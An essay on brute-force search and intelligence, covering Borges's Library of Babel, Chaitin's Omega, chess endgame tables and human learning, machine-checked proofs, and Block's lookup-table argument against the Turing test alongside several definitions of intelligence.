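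Philosophers disagree about whether any of these programs would feel anything. Some hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, while others think it takes a living body or a particular kind of physical process. Anyone who gives the first view even a modest probability has a strong reason not to run such a search, because it would involve so many programs.

There are partial safeguards. The reader suggested running programs from smallest to largest, so that the search stops before it reaches most of the large ones, but this doesn't exclude short programs that simulate whole worlds. A restricted programming language could exclude such worlds, but would also exclude some solutions. Hutter's 2002 algorithm searches through proofs about programs and runs only a few of the programs themselves, which should avoid most accidental simulations. However, it works only for problems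 with an exact specification, and the program it selects could still contain a mind.

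## What it takes to read and use the result

Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel" describes a library that contains every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and about 80 characters to a line, in an alphabet of 25 symbols. It therefore holds every play and proof short enough to fit, along with a life story for every reader. Generations of librarians have found almost nothing but gibberish, and one of their better discoveries is a page with the phrase "Oh time thy pyramids".

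The library is like the output of a brute-force search that lists every candidate and tests none of them.

### An address as long as the book

A book in the library has 1,312,000 characters, so there are 25^1,312,000 books, or about 10^1,834,097. To take a particular one off the shelf, a reader needs its address. Suppose the librarians write addresses in the same 25 symbols. No two books can share an address, and the number of addresses shorter than *N* characters is

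25 + 25² + … + 25^(N−1) < 25^N / 24

There are 25^N books of *N* characters, so fewer than one in 24 can have an address shorter than the book itself, and fewer than one in 90 trillion can have an address at least ten characters shorter. However the librarians number the shelves, the address of a typical book is about as long as the book, so a single catalogue entry would usually fill a volume.

In 2015 the writer Jonathan Basile put a version of the library online. The site calculates each page from its address instead of storing it. A page has 3,200 characters in an alphabet of 29 symbols, and a typical address is about 3,000 letters and digits long. Visitors can also look up the address of a page that contains a particular text, but they need to have the text already, because they search by typing it in.

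A program of a few lines could print the whole library, so the library has a very low Kolmogorov complexity. Choosing one book takes about 6.1 million bits of information, which the reader must supply. Similarly, a list of all ten thousand combinations doesn't help anyone open a bicycle lock.

A search with a test returns one combination, the one that passes the test. But anyone with the test and unlimited computing could run the same search, so the result gives them no new information. It only saves them the computation, which can be very valuable to a reader with limited time.

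### Information that takes too long to extract

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number in the 1970s that packs an extraordinary amount of useful information into very few digits. It is the probability that a program halts if someone chooses its bits by tossing a coin:

Ω = the sum of 2^−l over all programs that halt

Here *l* is the length of each program in bits, and no program is the beginning of another. The first *n* bits of Ω are enough to determine whether each program of up to *n* bits halts. There can be as many as 2^n such programs, so 20 bits may be enough to determine this for about a million programs.

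Someone who has the bits can use them by running all programs side by side and adding 2^−l to a running total whenever a program of *l* bits halts. Suppose the first three bits of Ω are 101, which puts Ω between 0.625 and 0.75. The running total will eventually reach 0.625. If a three-bit program is still running then, it will never halt, because halting would add 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75, which is more than Ω.

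With enough bits of Ω, the same procedure would settle many famous questions in mathematics. For example, a program can test the even numbers above 2 in turn and halt at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is true if and only if that program runs forever.

However, the running total can't reach the first *n* bits of Ω until every program of up to *n* bits that will ever halt has done so. This takes at least as long as the longest of those runs, whose length is a version of the busy beaver number and grows faster than any computable function of *n*. The *n* bits contain all the answers, but no physical reader could extract them unless *n* were very small.

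One book in Borges's library must begin with the first 10,000 bits of Ω, in some simple code, but no librarian could confirm which one. Running programs and adding up the probabilities of those that halt can eventually show that a candidate value is too low, but if the value is too high, the total never reaches it. In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu worked out the first 64 bits of Ω for one particular computer. To do so, they had to determine which short programs halt.

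Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the computation needed to produce a string from a short description. In its simplest version, the *logical depth* of a string is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, among programs no more than a few bits longer than the shortest. A string of ten million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it.

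Chess endgame tables are probably deep. In *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*, a post to a mathematics mailing list, Dubuque (1996) suggested that a huge table might be the shortest possible description of perfect endgame play. Henry Baker replied that an exhaustive search program is much shorter than a disc full of tables. Baker was right about length, but the short program has to run for a long time. The seven-piece tables took months to generate, and nobody knows a short program that produces them much faster.

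Bennett also proved that no fast process is likely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. The first *n* bits of Ω are shallow because they are random, while the list of which programs halt is extremely deep. A reader who starts with the bits and wants the list therefore has to do a long computation.

### Whether a waterfall plays chess

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle each argued that almost any physical object computes almost anything, if an observer interprets it the right way. The water in a waterfall, for example, starts in one of an enormous number of possible states, and a minute later the laws of physics have carried it to another. Different starting states lead to different final states.

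Suppose we label each of the waterfall's starting states with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with the same position and its best move. Under this labelling, the waterfall plays perfect chess. With other labels, it factors numbers or simulates a different waterfall. Searle concluded that computation has only the meaning an observer gives it.

In 2011 Scott Aaronson replied by considering how a player would use the waterfall to choose a move. The player has to turn the position on the board into a starting state of the water, let it fall, and turn the final state back into a move. But whoever wrote the labels matching the water's states to positions and moves had to know the best move already. Aaronson conjectured that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't consult one and takes about the same time and memory.

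Aaronson defended his insistence on "reasonable" labels against the objection that it rules out the awkward ones. He answered that every computational problem already includes a choice of how to write the inputs and outputs. For example, factoring is trivial if each number arrives as a list of its prime factors, but only because somebody else has already factored it.

Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating between them. If the translator is powerful enough to solve both problems, the translation proves nothing, because the translator could solve one directly without using the other. Computer scientists therefore restrict the translator, for example by giving it very little memory.

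Aaronson's reply explains why nobody has ever used a waterfall to win a chess game, but it depends on a conjecture whose proof would require detailed knowledge of how water falls. It also doesn't refute the view that only a mind can give symbols meaning.

### Measuring the reader's share of the work

The same reasoning suggests a way to measure *interpretive capacity*, which is whatever a user must already have to find, understand and act on what a search returns. Take a particular goal, and compare how much computation the reader needs with the result and without it:

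bits saved = log2 (work without the result ÷ work with the result)

The reader's share of the work is whatever remains to be done after the search has produced its result. If reaching the target would take the reader no more work without the result, the reader is doing all the work.

| What the reader gets | Goal | Work with it | Work without it | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right 128-bit key | Read a message | One decryption | About 2^127 decryptions | 127 |
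| Seven-piece chess tables | Find the best move | One lookup, perhaps a millisecond | Five months to generate the tables | About 34 |
| A list of all 128-bit keys | Read a message | About 2^127 decryptions | About 2^127 decryptions | 0 |
| A waterfall | Find the best move | As much as playing chess | As much as playing chess | 0, if Aaronson is right |
| The first *n* bits of Ω | Decide which programs halt | Finite, but beyond any computable bound | No general method exists | Unlimited |

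The last row shows why the saving isn't enough by itself. The bits of Ω make an impossible task possible, but they are useless to a reader who can't do the remaining work.

The saving also depends on the goal. Having the key saves 127 bits of search for a codebreaker who wants to read one message, but almost none for someone who wants to know whether the cipher has a weakness. The figure for how much work the goal would take without the result is usually an estimate, because nobody can rule out a faster method.

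### Chess players against perfect tables

The computation a human reader does is hard to count, but researchers can measure how well people do a task with and without help. The British artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard of this kind in 1988. A machine learning system meets his "ultra-strong" criterion if people who study what it has learned do better than people who study the same data unaided.

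Chess endgame tables are a good test of human readers because they contain a correct answer for every position but no explanations. Chess writers had regarded king and queen against king and rook as a win for the queen since the eighteenth century, and a book from 1895 analysed it for 130 pages. Ken Thompson later computed the complete table for this endgame for his chess machine Belle. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players at a tournament in New Jersey called the win quite easy, but repeatedly failed to win against Belle's perfect defence.

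One of them was the grandmaster Walter Browne, a former US champion. According to Rubery's newspaper column, *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, Browne first tried in 1978. He had the queen in a difficult position from which perfect play would win the rook or give checkmate within 31 moves. The fifty-move rule allowed him 50. After 45 moves he realized he wouldn't make it, and the game was a draw. He studied the ending and returned later that month for a rematch from a different position, in which he captured the rook on the 50th move.

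The two games show that a strong player with years of experience could know that a position was won and still be unable to win it. They can't show exactly how much the studying helped, because there were only two and they started from different positions.

The grandmaster and mathematician John Nunn later used the tables to write an explanation that people could learn. He divided the win into four stages. In the hardest stage, the defender keeps the rook on the third rank, and White has to move the queen away from a square where it looks dominant. Nunn thought a strong player could work out the final stage at the board but had to know the hardest one beforehand. The four pieces can stand on the board in about 15 million ways, but learning how to win from two positions is enough to get through this stage. Even so, Alexander Morozevich, then one of the world's best players, failed to win the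 ending against Dmitry Jakovenko in 2006.

Michie (1990), in *Brute Force in Chess and Science*, expected people to have much more trouble with larger endings. He allowed that someone might eventually master queen against rook, but thought that adding a white pawn one step from promotion, and giving Black a queen instead of the rook, would make the ending too hard to master. In one perfect line of play, the white king travels around the board more than once before the pawn can safely promote. Experts who studied that line doubted that anyone would ever understand the detailed reasons for it.

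In the chess ending with two bishops against a knight, experts had long believed that a defensive position from 1851 secured a draw, but Thompson's table showed that the bishops usually win, in up to 66 moves. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's leading endgame scholar, studied this ending but only partly mastered it.

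They then turned to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from the table and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that nobody use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the others, though the work was unpaid and they may have had other reasons for not replying.

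Players may also not need to master perfect play. Marc Le Brun, replying to Dubuque on the mailing list, suggested that simpler methods might still win, just a few moves later. Nunn's explanations support this for queen against rook, where some of the lines he recommends are slower than the table's but easier to follow.

More recent experiments suggest that people can learn from machines if somebody selects the lessons carefully. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted ideas that seemed new to human chess and kept those that another program could learn. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating them. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions, though four is a very small sample.

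A bad explanation can be worse than none. In 2021, Lun Ai, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues gave people machine-learned rules for simple two-player games. Compared with people who learned alone, those given rules that were simple enough and saved them mental effort played better, while those given rules that didn't meet this standard played worse.

A brute-force search could in principle look for good explanations too, by trying every possible lesson and testing whether it helps people play better. Each trial would take somebody's time, so the search would face the same limit as one that asks people to judge random plays.

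### Proofs that nobody can read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases that no person could check by hand. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. He wrote that if nobody can review the whole argument, belief in the theorem rests partly on an experiment with a machine.

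Dubuque complained instead that the proof added "merely a single bit of information" to mathematics. He compared it with a theorem about rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication. Nathan Jacobson proved that if every element of a ring equals some higher power of itself, the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Programs in the 1990s could prove this for particular small powers, but each proof covered only one power. Jacobson's proof covers all cases and comes from a general theory of how rings are built.

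The four-colour proof led to more than a yes or no. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler version with 633 cases and turned it into a reasonably fast method for colouring any map. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples also identified four numbers that explain why 7,825 is the limit. But somebody had to look for these things, and someone who reads only the verdict still learns only whether the statement is true.

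Alpöge and Claude's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, several times the length of Lean's entire mathematical library in 2025. A person reading ten seconds per line for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read it once, while one of the checkers took less than half an hour to check it.

Still, this proof started from an idea that Alpöge could describe, so it isn't like a list of cases. A formal proof also separates the statement of each intermediate result from its proof, so a reader can follow the statements and leave the proofs to the checker. Some of the length comes from Lean, which requires steps that mathematicians usually leave out. How much a person can learn from the proof will depend on how well somebody can summarize it, as Nunn did with the chess tables.

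Defenders of machine proofs can also point out that people already rely on proofs they haven't read. The classification of finite simple groups, a basic result in algebra, originally ran to more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles, and very few people have understood all of it. Careful reading doesn't guarantee certainty either. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to stack spheres, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof formally by computer, which confirmed it in 2014.

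### Using a result without understanding it

Mathematicians had been using the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if it is true, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard formula by less than

√x ln x / 8π

for all but small values of *x*. For *x* = 10^40, this gives the number of primes to within about one part in 3 × 10^17. Anyone can now rely on the bound without reading a line of the new proof.

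People can use much of what they want from a search without understanding why it works. The right key decrypts a message for someone who knows nothing about ciphers. Belle held off Browne without any understanding of endgames, and a person who looked up its moves in the table could have done the same. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and it relieved patients' pain for decades before John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971.

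Understanding can also mislead, and a good test can then be worth more than a sensible explanation. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a known warning of sudden death. When a large trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

A user often doesn't need to understand the result, but then has to trust the test, which requires knowing what it covered and how often it is wrong. Thompson's tables, for example, ignored the fifty-move rule. They correctly listed some positions with two bishops against a knight as wins in more than 50 moves, but in competition the defender could claim a draw. The newer Syzygy tables account for the rule. A player who knows only that a table lists a position as won can't tell whether the win holds under that rule.

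Someone also has to check that the test worked. Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of only one way to validate an endgame table, which was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two. They did so for two bishops against a queen, and spent many months dealing with incompatible tapes, disc space and software faults.

A drug that seems safe under the conditions tested can cause serious harm under others. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative that seemed remarkably safe for adults. Its makers had not established that it was safe in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Understanding how a drug works can suggest what else to test, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will foresee such harm.

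The user must also be able to carry out the answer. This is easy for a chess move and harder for a long plan. A person moving one disk per second would take 34 years to solve the 30-disk Towers of Hanoi. If the answer is a drug, the user needs a way to make it. Chemists published the structure of the cancer drug paclitaxel in 1971, but nobody made it from simple chemicals until 1994. In the meantime, manufacturers had to extract it from the bark of Pacific yew trees, and treating one patient could take several trees.

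## Whether a search that always succeeds would count as intelligent

Ken Thompson's endgame table held off a grandmaster, but few people would call a table intelligent. It seems a search can produce the same results as intelligence without being intelligent itself. Philosophers have explored this idea mainly by imagining a much larger table that can hold a conversation.

### A table that can talk

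In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The test suggests defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would fit this definition but have no intelligence.

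Block starts with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, so a large enough team could in principle pick out those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose the ones somebody's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the chosen strings. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a string that begins with it and types that string's second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds a string that begins with all three sentences so far and types the fourth.

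This machine can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of the pun and put it there. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so he plays brilliantly without knowing much about chess.

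Block also has a reason that doesn't depend on borrowing. In a footnote, he says that a machine of the same kind would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and nobody had chosen the replies. In his view, it is unintelligent because it only matches strings. He therefore holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*.

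A brute-force search could list all the strings without the team, but it would need a test for which ones are sensible. Block grants that someone could define "sensible", though he thinks it very doubtful. If people apply the test, they are still choosing the strings. If a program applies it, that program can already recognize a good reply to anything, so it could hold the conversation itself by trying replies until one passed, and the table would only save it time.

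### How large the table would be

Block estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, so there are 10^1,500 possible strings for a conversation of 100 sentences. A tree is smaller because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge says 50 sentences, the tree has about 10^750 final branches.

Even a very short conversation needs a huge table. Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit per character, or five per word, so there are about 2^25, or 34 million, likely five-word messages. To cover three such messages from the judge, the table needs a reply for each of 2^75 likely sequences. If each reply is also five words long, the replies take up about 120 billion terabytes, more than all the digital storage in the world. Each further message multiplies the size by 34 million. By the twelfth message, when the judge has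 typed only 60 words, the number of replies is greater than 10^90, Lloyd's estimate of how many bits the matter and radiation in the universe could store.

These figures leave out unusual messages, which a real judge would be free to type. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows messages of up to 500 characters made from the 10,000 commonest words, with a few invented words and some punctuation. That gives about 10^367 possible messages. Over 50 exchanges, the tree has about 10^18,350 branches. (The paper prints 10^17,500, which seems to be a slip.)

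Block suggested that tricks might shrink the table enough to fool a judge, especially since people in a long test also get bored and ramble. McDermott answered that no known trick would shrink a table this large by much. A program that was small enough and still passed would have to handle grammar and meaning and keep track of the conversation, and it would no longer be a table.

### What passing the test would show

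If no table of this kind can exist, a machine that passes the Turing test must work some other way. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this point to defend the test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In an *interactive proof*, one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Luck could explain a few right answers, but the chance of being fooled falls exponentially with the number of questions.

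Suppose judges draw *k* conversations at random from all possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of them. If it could really manage fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of such a good result would be below

e^(−k/16)

That probability is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10^27 for 1,000. The judges can therefore be practically certain that the machine has a general ability, although they have seen only a tiny sample of what it can do.

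A machine that knew the questions beforehand could store just those answers, so the judges have to keep the questions secret. A transcript therefore proves little to anyone else, because they can't tell whether the questions were unpredictable. A machine that didn't know the questions would need a table covering a large fraction of all possible conversations. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store 10^200 bits, enough for a table of English conversations about 670 characters long, or less than a minute of talk. Even if that estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1,000, a five-minute conversation would be long enough to rule out a table.

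Shieber's argument relies on a limit on memory, not time, so it doesn't rule out every kind of brute force. A small program could store no replies and search for each one when needed, much as Shannon's full chess search would work out each move. Physics rules this out too, except for short replies. A random string of 100 characters has a chance of about one in 2^375 of resembling ordinary English, so finding one that does would use up most of the 399 bits of search that Lloyd's universe allows. Most strings that resemble English would still not be sensible replies.

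Block's answer to all arguments about size is that his machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence just is the capacity for sensible conversation is about what the word means, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, even if nobody could build the machine. Block also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole table might fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information however finely matter divides, but he accepts that the machine is conceivable.

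So Shieber and Block are both right, because they are answering different questions. A machine that passes a thorough test in our universe is almost certainly not a table, so passing is good evidence that it is something more than one. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection, not to have shown that whatever passes is intelligent. His argument doesn't apply to an unbounded search, which by definition has as much memory as it needs. If such a search passed, the judges would learn nothing about how it worked.

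Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, are less willing to imagine unlimited resources. They endorse the computer scientist Ian Parberry's claim that computation uses resources in every possible world. A person searching an enormous table by hand would take so long to reply that nobody would mistake the result for conversation. This is a good objection to stories in which a person does the searching, but not to Block's machine, which can be as fast as the story requires.

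Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, instead uses the table to argue that a computer could pass the test in principle. Suppose two people never need to exchange more than 10^20 bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A finite table could then hold a suitable response to every possible exchange. Someone who thinks machines can't pass therefore has to argue that they would need too much time or memory, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving that soon.

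Aaronson also considers the view that a compact program would have a mind while a table with identical behaviour would not, because a program can be compact only if it represents concepts, learns and reasons, as a mind does. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting, since it would make efficiency part of what separates minds from other things, but is "reluctant to take a position". Inferring reasoning from compactness is plausible for programs that also run quickly, but weaker for an unbounded search, because a program that blindly enumerates candidates is about as compact as a program can be.

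### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott doubts that the lookup table is as stupid as it looks. The clerk people imagine, who looks up answers without understanding them, is only one part of the machine. McDermott thinks we should judge the table as a whole, and that how it came to exist then matters a great deal.

Suppose first that actors fill in the table. If one actor answers the judge while pretending to be Aunt Bertha, this is cheating, because the judge is talking to a person. Now suppose that 10^367 actors each record a reply to a different possible next message, and the judge receives the one that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, with a delay. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually record the entire table before the test begins. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to actors, so he disqualifies any table made by people.

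McDermott then proposes another way to make such a table. He imagines that cognitive science succeeds and somebody writes a program that thinks like Aunt Bertha. Programmers routinely use software that rewrites programs to run faster, for example by working out in advance any result that doesn't depend on new input. Applied without limit, the same methods would add a branch for every message the judge might type, work out the reply in each branch, and repeat this for the rest of the hour-long conversation. The result would be Block's table. Each step preserves the program's behaviour and requires no thought, so McDermott asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent.

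I think his own argument about the actors gives an answer. To work out a reply in each branch, the rewriting software has to carry out the program's steps for that message, so building the table means running the simulated Aunt Bertha through every possible conversation. If running her program produces thought, the thinking happened while the table was being built, and the judge receives a recording of it, as with the actors.

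McDermott's argument still makes it harder to dismiss a machine as unintelligent on the grounds that it has a tree of replies. Any program that converses for an hour has such a tree, since it can receive only finitely many messages in that time. A computer needs only about 61,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes, to mark a place in McDermott's tree. An intelligent program and a stored table can share the same tree but differ in how they get from one place in it to the next. This supports Block's view that the process matters, although McDermott set out to refute Block's argument.

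### Whether the fault is in the behaviour

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but denies that its inner workings are the reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine's use of language shows the lack, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there might be chaos inside a person's head.

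The machine does behave differently from a person in some ways. It runs out of replies after an hour, and it can't discuss anything that happened after the team finished writing them. Block considered both limits. People can't converse for 500 years either, and the team could write enough replies to last a human lifetime. An intelligent castaway would also know nothing of recent events. A judge might notice that the machine gives the same answers whenever someone repeats a conversation, but Block's first version avoids this by choosing at random among the strings that fit.

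Block can therefore remove each difference that someone points out by making the table bigger. If this eventually removes every difference, a behaviourist has to call the table intelligent, along with any unbounded search that always produces the right behaviour. Ben-Yami's position avoids that result only if there is some difference that no finite table could remove.

### Definitions that ignore the cost of computing

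Definitions of intelligence disagree about an unbounded search mainly because they treat cost differently. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which an agent's intelligence is how well it can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter's formula for this is

score = the sum of 2^−K(μ) × V(μ) over all computable environments μ

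Here *K(μ)* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and *V(μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect there. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. The formula doesn't include computation, so an agent that thinks for a trillion years before each move scores no lower for it. AIXI, the uncomputable agent that considers every program, gets the highest possible score.

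Mistakes made in the environment itself do lower an agent's score under the formula. An agent that tries every action in the environment misses rewards while it searches, which it could avoid by trying the actions in a mental model instead. Unlimited computation improves the score only when the agent has learned enough to build that model. A search that can only open locks would also score badly, because locks are a small part of the environments included in the score.

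*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* also quotes the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, whose definition requires finding a solution "rapidly" in what seems to be an immense search space. The laptop that could run any finite search in a minute would qualify. Ray Kurzweil's definition, on the same page, is the ability to make the best use of limited resources, which does not cover a searcher with unlimited resources.

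### Definitions that include efficiency

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimization excludes blind search. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Efficiency Theory*, makes brute force the zero point of the scale and defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force. But Levin's search seems to have this ability even though it works entirely by brute force, because it finds efficient algorithms by trying every program. To exclude it, the definition would have to count the computation used to design the algorithm as well as the computation used to run it.

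AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Block's table does badly by this definition because it contains every answer in advance. A search through all short programs could do well, even with an enormous amount of computation, because it might find the right rule from three examples. Chollet mentions the amount of computation as a possible addition but leaves it out of the main definition.

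Chollet published a set of visual puzzles with the paper. The winner of a 2020 contest based on them solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, largely by brute-force search through combinations of simple operations. The organizers of later contests began reporting the cost of each solution alongside the score.

Šekrst and Skansi also want efficiency to count toward intelligence, and say that a giant lookup table computes answers without really solving problems. They compare this to the death of a spouse, which ends marital problems but isn't the right solution to them. But the table does give the right answer, while the death doesn't give anyone the happy marriage they wanted.

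Block thought an efficiency requirement was the wrong way to fix the definition of intelligence. After Daniel Dennett pressed him on the point, he considered a definition that requires sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. If this means postponing the explosion for long enough, a big enough table might qualify. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because our brains may use methods that would also explode on longer problems. The definition also refers to the process behind the replies, so accepting it means accepting Block's main point.

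Block added that efficiency might not be enough for intelligence either. A computer could predict someone's replies by calculating the path of every particle in their body. The work would grow steadily rather than exponentially with the length of the conversation, but Block suspected that the computer would be simulating thought, not thinking. This example is much less convincing than the lookup table, because the calculation reproduces everything that happens in the person's brain. Shieber reports that Block later agreed the passage went too far.

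### The trouble with dividing by resources

The simplest way to include efficiency is to divide what a searcher achieves by the resources it has. Suppose a woman has $5, which is enough to solve a problem, and then inherits a million dollars. Her score falls by a factor of about 200,000, though she is no less intelligent.

Counting only the money she spends solves that problem, but the score per trial still falls for any searcher that keeps going to get a better result, because each extra bit takes twice as many trials. A random search gets about 10 bits from 1,024 trials and 20 bits from 1,048,576. Its score per trial is 512 times lower in the longer run, although the searcher hasn't changed.

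A better measure is the whole curve of results against resources, which economists call a production function. It lets us compare two searchers at any given budget, and unused resources don't affect it. But in a finite space with a perfect test, every search that eventually tries everything finds the best outcome, so all their curves end at the same height. Comparing them at an unlimited budget therefore can't distinguish an intelligent search from blind enumeration.

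A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gave a more basic reason why the division fails there. Something is a resource only if using it for one thing means you can't use it for another. An unbounded search gives up nothing by running another trillion trials, so computation isn't a resource for it and there is nothing to divide by. On this view, such a search is neither efficient nor inefficient.

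The following table compares the verdicts, assuming a perfect test and unlimited time and memory.

| Definition | What counts against a searcher | Unbounded search | Block's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test | Unconvincing replies | Intelligent if it can converse | Intelligent |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward lost in the environment | Intelligent if it copes with many environments | Intelligent only at conversation |
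| Lenat and Feigenbaum | Slowness | Intelligent on a fast enough machine | Intelligent if looking up counts as finding |
| Yudkowsky | Resources used | Not intelligent, if computation counts as a resource | Not intelligent |
| Yampolskiy | Doing no better than brute force | Not intelligent, unless it finds efficient algorithms | Not intelligent |
| Chollet | Prior knowledge and experience needed | Possibly intelligent, if it searches programs | Not intelligent |
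| Block | Too simple a process | Probably not intelligent | Not intelligent |

I'm inclined to accept Block's verdict on the table. He suggests that an intelligent process may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but he doesn't say how rich the process has to be, so his argument doesn't settle whether a more complicated search would count as intelligent.

Block accepts that a machine designed by people can have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. By the same reasoning, a planner found by blindly enumerating programs would itself be intelligent, even though the enumeration could be as simple as counting.
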